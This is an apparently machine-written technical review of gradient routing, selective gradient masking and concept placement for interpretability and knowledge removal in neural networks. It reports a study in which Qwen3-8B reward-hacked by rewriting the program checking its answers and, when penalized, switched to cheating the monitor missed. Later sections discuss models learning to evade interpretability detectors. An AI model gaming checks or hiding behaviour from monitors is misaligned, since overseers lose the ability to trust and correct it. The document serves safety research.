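Most of the methods so far use concept labels to compute an extra loss. Gradient routing uses them to decide which parts of the network each example can update, and in its basic form it adds no loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reserves part of a network, such as one coordinate or a group of neurons, for a concept. The whole network still makes the prediction for a labelled example, but in the masked layers the resulting update changes only the reserved part.

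### What the mask does to one token

The method takes one extra line of code per layer:

x = mask × act + (1 − mask) × detach(act)

Here act is the layer's output, and detach makes a copy that passes no gradient back. Suppose a layer turns the input (1, 3) into the activation (2, 1), and the first coordinate is reserved. A labelled token gets the mask (1, 0), so x is still (2, 1).

The mask acts in the backward pass. Suppose the gradient of the loss is (−0.5, 0.3), so the loss would fall if the first coordinate rose and the second fell. The mask turns this gradient into (−0.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights for the first coordinate change by 0.05 × (1, 3) = (0.05, 0.15), and those for the second don't change. The same input now gives (2.5, 1), instead of the (2.5, 0.7) it would have given without the mask.

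An unlabelled token gets the mask (1, 1) and trains everything, including the reserved coordinate. Masks can also be fractional, which slows learning, or negative, which reverses it.

### The California dimension

One experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes very close to placing a concept in a direction chosen beforehand. They trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every coordinate of the residual stream except the first.

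After training, the token whose output weights aligned most closely with that coordinate was "California", followed by variants of the word, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Further down the ranking were "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds". These related words aligned with the coordinate even though the masks had applied only to "California".

Cloud and colleagues could then steer the text by changing that one coordinate. They subtracted 30 from it after layer 10 and sampled five passages. Four mentioned California, often clumsily, while none of the five passages sampled without steering did. They had to subtract because California had settled at the negative end of the axis. A mask determines which axis a concept uses but not which end, whereas an anchor loss determines both.

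This is good evidence that developers can choose an axis for a concept in a real, if small, language model. The labels were easy to produce, since a program can find every "California" without error. But the coordinate was not exclusive to California: the 300 closest tokens included "Japan", "Kenya", "timeout" and "villain". The experiment didn't measure how much the masks raised prediction error, or what happens when someone suppresses the coordinate. Cloud and colleagues suspect that simply giving many concepts their own places in this way would raise the training loss considerably.

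### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain the related words by a process they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part. Those features then help predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network and makes it less likely to learn the same features.

A small calculation shows how much of this follows just from making predictions together. Suppose the right output for a concept is 1, and the network's output is a + b, where b comes from the reserved part and a from everything else. Both start at zero and learn at the same speed. A share q of the concept's examples carry labels and train only b, while the others train both. Then a grows 1 − q times as fast as b, and training ends with

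a = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

When half the examples are labelled, a ends at 1/3, so deleting the reserved part removes two thirds of the output. Data filtering, which deletes the labelled examples before training, would give a = 1, because the network would learn everything from the unlabelled half.

With 1% labelled, though, a ends at 0.497, hardly better than with no labels. For masking to work when labels are scarce, the reserved part must also receive a larger share of each correction. This can happen because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the strength of the feature it reads. If the reserved part has a feature of strength 0.8 and the rest has one of strength 0.1, the update to the weight that reads the reserved feature is eight times as large as the update to the weight that reads the other.

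Both effects can occur only if the reserved part of the network helps predict unlabelled examples. DEMix, an earlier method, sends labelled and unlabelled text through separate sub-networks, so neither effect can occur there.

### Stories, viruses and a grid

To test partial labels, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter transformer on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, routed gradients from the labeled tree stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. Whenever some tree stories had no label, this reduced the model's ability to predict tree stories more than filtering did. The advantage remained after they retrained the models on 64 tree stories. When all the tree stories had labels, filtering withstood retraining best. DEMix made the model worse at tree stories only when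 all of them had labels.

The experiment also used labels for whole stories to mask single tokens, by comparing how often each token appears in tree stories and in other stories. "Tree" got the strongest mask, "bird" a partial one, and "the" none. This could also work for a label like "about biology", although words that often appear in biology texts but aren't about biology would get partial masks too.

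Two things weaken the comparison with filtering. For the most strongly masked tokens, the method updated the original neurons at −0.75 times the normal learning rate, which partly trained the model to predict those tokens badly. The deletion also damaged ordinary stories. In one sample, a character finds a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", with the word "tree" missing.

Damage was a bigger problem in a model with 700 million parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion was not selective at first. A short repair on web text, followed by retraining on two biology examples, reduced the increases to 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. The effect did extend beyond the 20 routed tokens, since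 the loss on biology rose almost as much with those tokens excluded from the measurement.

The paper's scarcest labels were in a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a small network learned from rewards to move around a 5 × 5 grid. It was supposed to reach a square with a diamond and avoid one with a ghost. Each of these two squares had a small chance of being observed, and the training program could identify which one the network had reached only if that square was observed. The network's input included which squares were observed, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

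With ordinary training, the network did behave this way, avoiding observed ghosts and going to unobserved ones when they were closer. With routing, observed episodes trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, and unobserved episodes trained both. The diamond module alone behaved usefully with 1% of squares observed, and with 5% observed it matched other methods that had six times as much observation.

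Besides the masks, the network had a gate that chose between the modules, and an extra loss trained the gate on the observed episodes. Without the gate, the modules' specialization tended to fade during training. The final network would still walk through a ghost on the shortest path to a diamond.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. Blocking a gradient at an activation stops it from reaching earlier layers, which disturbs their training. Activation masking also fails to protect some of the weights that write to the residual stream. The paper's version, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all gradients normally and then zeroes those of the weights that shouldn't be updated.

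The method divides the training data into three groups. Text labelled with the concept trains only the weights reserved for that concept. Unlabelled text trains all the weights. Text confidently identified as free of the concept passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.

For their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then left growing shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When every Spanish story was labelled, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as masking did. Masking removed more at every level of missing labels they tested, but the masked model was worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss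 was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of training.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or 0.7%. Filtering would have 100% leakage by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage was at most 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

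The trend is encouraging, but the leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can leave a model assigning unrealistically low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by refitting a simple adjustment to each token's score, but they didn't apply the correction to the leakage measurements.

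They also varied the false positive rate by labelling some English stories as Spanish. Masking still removed more Spanish than filtering at most combinations of error rates, but not when every Spanish story was labelled correctly. The errors were all random, so the experiment didn't test a labelling program that always misses the same kind of text.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They used the site's topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Many other articles contain some biology, so the labels were naturally incomplete. They compared masking against a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

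The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on biology it took to bring the model back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
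| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge is 6% in the main text and 5% in the detailed analysis. The filters have negative penalties because the compute saved on biology was used to train on other articles, so masking's penalty is at least 15 points higher than theirs.

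A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text, relearned biology in 50 steps. The masked model took about seven times as long. A weakly filtered model with equally good general knowledge took about as long as the masked model, though the masked model recovered faster at first.

For concept placement, the more important result is that the model was already poor at biology before the reserved weights were deleted, with a penalty of 85%. The masks had mostly prevented it from learning the subject, probably because one attention head and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer were too few to learn it from the labelled articles. When Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons and let biology articles train some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. Developers who want a working concept in a known place would need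 something closer to that version.

### Larger models and systematic errors

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested gradient routing in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, deleting a module had about the same effect at every model size as filtering its subject out of the training data. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

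They also trained 800-million-parameter models with half of the data unlabelled. After deletion, the routed model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Routing's advantage over filtering when labels are missing therefore extends beyond very small models, but nobody has shown it at 5 billion parameters.

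*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answers. The labelling errors were systematic because the monitor that flagged cheating recognized only one of three ways to cheat. Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the frozen model and let the flagged attempts train only one set.

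Penalizing flagged attempts instead led the model to switch to a kind of cheating that the monitor didn't detect, which it used about 26% of the time. With routing, the model cheated in the way the monitor could detect, and deleting the reserved neurons cut all cheating to 1.6%, below the 4.7% rate before this training. But this isn't evidence of absorption, because the model never took up the other two ways of cheating, so there was almost no unlabelled cheating to absorb.

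Smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model tested this better, because in some of them the model kept using undetected tricks throughout training. Routing often reduced cheating substantially, even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the cases it could recognize. But it could also fail, as in one task where the model earned extra reward for adding words like "indeed" and "actually" to its sums. Swapping which of those words the monitor recognized left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. For routing to work, what the reserved neurons learn from labelled cases has to carry over to unlabelled ones, and it sometimes doesn't when the labelling errors are systematic.

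The evidence that routing tolerates missing labels is stronger than the evidence for absorption, the proposed explanation, which is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each language would change each part of their bilingual model without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish would have changed the reserved part much more than the rest, as absorption predicts. But the unreserved part would have received updates of similar size from both languages. Ward and colleagues did not find such a strong separation in their own exploratory runs, and Roland and colleagues list the explanation as untested.

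Routing also seems to need to start before the model learns the concept. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied Shilov and colleagues' masking rule to a pretrained model with extra sub-networks for hazardous knowledge. With those sub-networks deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge, because the masks had kept new knowledge out of the original weights but hadn't removed what those weights already contained.

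### Masks and anchors

A mask determines which weights are updated, whereas an anchor loss pushes activations towards a chosen direction. In the earlier example, if the first coordinate did not affect the prediction, its gradient would be zero and the labelled token would not update the reserved part. An anchor loss would still push the activation towards the chosen direction, so it can create a strong signal that the model never uses. With masks alone, only the task gradient shapes the reserved part, so whatever forms there has been useful for prediction at some point.

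The weakness of masks is that they don't control what the unreserved part represents. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder for handwritten digits, whose middle layer had 32 numbers. Digits 0–4 could train only the first half of that layer, and digits 5–9 only the second. A new decoder then tried to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. When each group of digits also had its own decoder during training, the errors were:

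| Training | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Masks and a penalty on large activations | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With masks alone, the second half was almost as good for the digits it had never trained on, because the strokes in a 7 also help describe a 4. Only the added penalty, which included a small term against correlation between the halves, kept the two groups separate. The repulsion losses in the colour experiments have a similar effect, so keeping a concept out of other places may require an extra loss with either method.

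Masks can still affect the geometry of representations indirectly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that confining biology to part of a model with Selective Gradient Masking also made the model's representations of biology more distinct from those of other text.

The methods also treat false positives differently. A mask stops the rest of the network from learning from a wrongly labelled passage, so the passage's content may be lost when developers delete the reserved part. An anchor lets the whole network learn from the passage but pulls the passage's activations towards the wrong concept. Masks are therefore likely to waste more training data than anchors when labels are plentiful but imprecise. This waste matters less if only one passage in a thousand has a label.

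Nobody appears to have compared the two methods directly. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes gradient routing as closely related to anchoring and says its literature review missed it. The published results don't show which works better, because the anchoring experiments used colours while most of the routing experiments used text. Trying both on Fraser's colour transformer with the same labels would take little compute, and could also show whether a mask can put red on its axis with as few as one labelled equation in a thousand.

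## Testing whether the model uses the concept where it was placed

A high projection on v doesn't show that any later layer reads v. The network could compute its output from another copy of the concept, or from both copies, and the projections would look the same.

Ordinary language models also show a gap between what researchers can read and what the model uses. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured both during the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used probes to measure how well a concept could be read from the activations, and the gradient of the next-token prediction loss to measure how sensitive that loss was to small changes along the probe's directions. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early in training and then fell, while the probes'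 performance levelled off without a matching decline.

Applying the same measure to a placed direction would take little compute. It compares the share of the squared gradient that lies along v with 1/d, the average share for a random direction. If d is 2,048 and v gets 1/256 of the squared gradient, its share is eight times the average, which is a score of 3 on the base-2 logarithmic scale that Wang and colleagues use. They then subtract the score of a control probe trained on random labels. But a gradient describes only very small changes. A slight change along v could leave the output unchanged even if removing the whole component would make the network fail, so the measure doesn't replace an intervention.

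A concept can also matter in regions of depth where it barely shows up in the activations. Henry intervened in such regions and still reduced the separation between sentences with and without the concept by 63 percentage points on average, nearly as much as in the regions where it was most visible.

### What four tests can tell apart

Developers can suppress v, try to decode the concept from what remains, check other concepts for damage, and measure how fast the network relearns the concept after they delete v from the weights. The table shows the expected results in some idealized cases.

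| What the network does | Task performance on the concept, v suppressed | Concept still decodable | Other concepts | Relearning after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the concept only at v | Fails | No | Intact | Slow |
| Uses v and a second copy | Drops a little or not at all | Yes | Intact | Fast |
| Has an unused marker at v and uses another copy | Unchanged | Yes | Intact | Nothing to relearn |
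| Uses v and has an unused spare copy | Fails | Yes | Intact | Probably fast |
| Shares v with another concept | Fails | No | Damaged | Slow |

No single column distinguishes all five cases. For example, a network with a spare copy of the concept passes the suppression test, but someone who fine-tunes it later may only have to connect that copy.

### Suppressing the placed direction

If suppressing v impairs the tasks that need the concept and leaves other tasks alone, the model was using v. If suppressing v changes nothing, v may be an unused marker, or the model may have a second copy of the concept that is enough by itself. Suppose a network answers "biology" when its projections on two copies add up to more than 0.5, and each projection is 1. Suppressing either copy leaves a total of 1, so the answer changes only if both are suppressed. If v were only a marker, suppressing the other copy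 alone would change the answer. Developers therefore have to find the other copy to tell these cases apart, and placement was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

Language models seem to have several routes to the same fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part by contributing more than usual, an effect known as self-repair.

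Normalization alone can produce some compensation. Suppose a state is (3, 1, 2), where the first coordinate is v, the second holds another copy of the concept, and the third holds something else. Dividing by the length gives (0.80, 0.27, 0.53). Suppressing v before normalizing gives (0, 0.45, 0.89), which makes the second copy two thirds stronger. The effect is small in a stream with thousands of dimensions, where v contributes little to the total length, but it could matter in the 64-dimensional colour transformer.

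A later layer could also write the concept back onto v from another copy. Suppressing v at one layer would miss this, so a thorough test should also suppress v at every layer from that layer on and compare the two results.

Adding v to the activations is a weaker test than removing it. If the model writes about biology when v is added, then v can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. So successful steering at one strength doesn't show that a direction stands for one concept. A placed direction would need testing at several strengths and in combination with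 other directions.

### Decoding what is left

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, removed them, and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a placed concept, developers would first remove v, then fit a new probe to what remains. If the probe succeeds, they can remove its direction too and repeat. The number of rounds roughly indicates how widely the network has spread the concept. A linear probe can miss a copy that only a nonlinear layer could read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

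A successful probe doesn't prove that there is a second copy either, because the probe may be detecting related concepts. Suppose half the test passages are about biology, and medicine comes up in 60% of those and 10% of the rest. A probe that detects only medicine, and predicts "biology" whenever it is present, is right on 60% of the biology passages and 90% of the others, or 75% overall. Its accuracy would still be 75% if biology were removed perfectly. Developers can bring that probe down to 50% by choosing test passages so that medicine is equally common in both groups, but they can only do this for the related concepts they think of.

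Choosing the direction v in advance removes one source of ambiguity from this test. If a probe had found the direction, a leftover signal could mean that the probe was slightly off. Because developers chose v themselves, it has no estimation error, so any leftover signal comes from the network or the test passages.

### Checking for damage elsewhere

With anchoring alone, suppressing red worked cleanly, but ablating the same axis also destroyed cyan. The damage test has to check each of the other concepts separately, because an average over all inputs can hide the loss of one.

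The usual control, removing a random direction, is a weak test. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Henry reports that removing a concept's direction at the layer where it is most visible has 607 times the effect of removing a random one, but only 3.6 times the effect of intervening at a layer just outside that region. For a placed direction, a fairer control would be the direction of an unrelated concept that varies about as much between inputs.

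The effect of disturbing a direction also depends on more than the concept it carries. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or simple word relations, in 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The directions they found after training lay mostly where the model's output weights vary little from word to word. In Gemma and Llama models, pushing activations along high-variance directions raised prediction error more than pushing them along low-variance ones.

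An axis that developers pick before training could become either low-variance or high-variance, because the output weights are still random when they pick it. If it becomes high-variance, suppressing it might make the text ungrammatical as well as remove the concept, so its variance is worth measuring before blaming poor results on a shared concept.

### Relearning a deleted concept

A low score after an intervention can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer shows it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Retraining the model can distinguish the two cases. In the gradient masking experiments, the masked model relearned biology far more slowly than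 one treated after training, which supports intervening early.

Whether fine-tuning can restore a placed direction after weight ablation depends on which weights were zeroed. Suppose a concept of strength x reaches the output only through the placed direction v, with a writing weight a and a reading weight b, so that it contributes abx. The gradient for a is proportional to bx, and the gradient for b is proportional to ax. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so ordinary fine-tuning can never restore the direction, and anything the model relearns has to form in other dimensions. If developers zero only a, b keeps its value and a starts to recover at the first step.

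This protection is weak, because anyone with the weights can set a and b to small random values before fine-tuning. But it makes the test more informative, since fast relearning must come from something outside v if nobody resets a and b.

Relearning speed needs a baseline, because a model trained on medicine will learn biology quickly even if its training data contained no biology. The best baseline is a model trained on the same data with the biology removed. If the ablated model relearns biology faster than the baseline learns it, the ablation left some of that knowledge in place. Suppression can't pass this test because it doesn't change the weights, and anyone running the model can leave it out.

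### Finding the direction afterwards for 48 cents

Placement also needs an advantage over finding a concept's direction after training, which has become very cheap. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) found directions for 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the only human input was a sentence describing it and its opposite, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward. Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in matched pairs with a shared setup. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sides. The stories cost about $500 in total, or $0.48 per concept.

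Telling stories with the concept from stories with its opposite takes far fewer examples than estimating the concept's direction reliably. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how well the stories were told apart by how often a story with the concept scores above one with its opposite. They measured the reliability of the direction by the cosine between two vectors computed from separate sets of stories.

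| Stories per side | Ranked correctly | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81–93% | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 98.5–99.7% | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two halves of the full 1,000 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

If the errors in the two vectors are independent, the cosine between the vectors is roughly the share of each one's squared length that is signal. With eight stories, more than half of the squared length is noise, which puts each vector about 49° from the direction it estimates. The vector still sorts stories well because the noise mostly points in directions where the two kinds of story don't differ. So a vector that sorts stories accurately can still be a poor guide to which direction to remove.

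The vectors also picked out their concepts in samples of real conversations and web text. Among the passages with the most extreme projections, a judge model confirmed at least one example of every concept, and at least 16 examples for about 99% of concepts. This test didn't measure how many examples the vectors missed. When Scherbakov and colleagues added the vectors to the activations, the judge's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 at the best settings. Hewitt's objection to steering evidence applies to these scores too.

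Their method treats a pair of opposing concepts as the unit because contrasting a concept with different opposites can give different directions. The direction for honesty as opposed to deception may differ from the direction for honesty as opposed to tactlessness. An anchor loss has only positive labels, so it implicitly contrasts the concept with everything else in the training data. A narrower contrast would have to be built into the data, for example with matched stories.

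Vectors like these could also test a placed direction. Developers could compute the difference between averages in an anchored model, suppress v, and compute it again. If the concept's original difference has a cosine of 0.95 with v, suppression leaves 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of its squared length. With 128 stories per side, noise would account for 7–9% of a vector, so a remainder of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 500 stories, noise would account for about half a percent. These figures assume that the anchored model's activations are as noisy as those of the 8-billion-parameter models. Developers could also use the other thousand vectors to check whether suppressing v damaged other concepts.

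### Can researchers just read the neurons?

If finished networks are easy enough to read, there is less reason to arrange them in advance. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly are. The standard view has been that a single neuron, meaning one hidden unit in a layer, mixes several unrelated concepts. Cammarata attributes most of the early evidence for that view to weak tools and to flaws in the architecture of one old image model. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

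Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, which look unrelated, but it simply adds the name "John" in each case.

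Larger models require reading more neurons, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Readable neurons wouldn't show where a concept lies in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many nearly perpendicular features into the stream even if they don't do so in their neurons. An anchor acts on the stream, so readable neurons wouldn't weaken the case for reserving a direction there.

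For removal, the more important finding is that facts take several paths through the network. Readable neurons make those paths easier to list, but someone still has to find and cut each one. Readable neurons could also help developers check a placed concept. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so developers can compute that vector's cosine with v from the weights. Neurons that add biology information to the stream but have a cosine near zero with v would be a good place to look first for a second copy of the concept.

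### What placement has to add

Placement seems hard to justify for detecting a concept. A found vector costs less than a dollar, doesn't affect pretraining, and can cover a concept nobody had thought of when training began. Placement requires the list of concepts in advance, takes up space in the network, and has loss weights that need tuning. It does offer a direction that stays fixed throughout training, whereas a found vector has to be recomputed at each checkpoint.

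The case for anchoring is better when the goal is to remove a concept, because a search after training can miss copies of it, as Manifund's project page stresses. An anchor doesn't rule out missed copies either, so to be useful for removal it has to make them measurably rarer in the tests. Fraser and Wielopolski say only that shaping representations in advance may be more tractable than analysing them afterwards.

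A direct comparison, which nobody seems to have run, would use two small language models trained on the same text. Researchers would use the same labels to anchor the concept in one model during training and to find a vector for it in the other after normal training. They would then suppress each direction at several strengths and plot how much of the concept was removed against the damage to everything else. Placement would be worthwhile if it removed more of the concept for the same damage, or if the concept took longer to relearn after deletion, provided that either gain outweighed any drop in general capability.

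Inexact placement might also be useful. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* suggests reserving more dimensions than a concept needs and searching only those for it after training. This would narrow the search, but the method would still depend on the network keeping the concept inside the reserved space.

### Does the training teach a model to look interpretable?

Some critics call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch. The forum post on Guide Labs' Steerling-8B raised this worry about concept labels, since the labelled concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions.

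*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring never penalizes a network for having a concept, so it doesn't push the network to hide it. The post adds that developers intervene only after training, and it expects anchoring to help the network learn the concept.

This answers the worry about hiding better than the worry about appearances. An anchor loss could still produce a marker at v that the model doesn't use, and only an intervention would reveal that it is unused.

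The reply is weaker for the isolated design, because its repulsion losses also act on unlabeled examples of the concept. Under the earlier formula, a recognizable kind of example that gets the label with probability s settles at a projection of λs/(2μ), where λ and μ are the weights of the anchor and the repulsion. The table assumes λ = 1, μ = 0.05 and no effect from the main task.

| Kind of biology passage | Chance of a label | Projection on v |
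|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 8% | 0.8 |
| News reports | 2% | 0.2 |
| Children's stories | 0% | 0 |

The network still needs biology to predict the words in the children's stories, so training favors representing it somewhere other than v. A monitor reading v would rate those stories as free of biology, and suppressing v would not remove the network's representation of the biology in them. Although the loss did not penalize the concept itself, the training signal moved the unlabelled cases away from v, where developers look. For a concept like deception, the cases a labeller consistently misses are likely to be the subtle ones, which matter most.

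The real effect is probably milder than the table shows, because networks share features between similar examples. In the colour experiments, pure red was unlabelled 92% of the time and still ended up at v, because the labelled and unlabelled reds were the same input. Children's stories and research papers share some vocabulary, so the labelled papers would probably pull the stories part of the way to v. The repulsion is also unrelated to what the model gains from deception, unlike a penalty for getting caught. But if developers later fine-tune the model to keep its projection on v low, they are training against a detector in the ordinary sense, and this reply no longer applies.

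Researchers could measure the problem in Fraser's colour language by labelling equations that contain the word "red" but never those that contain "#f00", and training the transformer with and without repulsion. If "#f00" had a lower projection on v with repulsion, and suppressing v had less effect on equations containing "#f00", the loss would be making unlabelled cases harder to detect and suppress through v.
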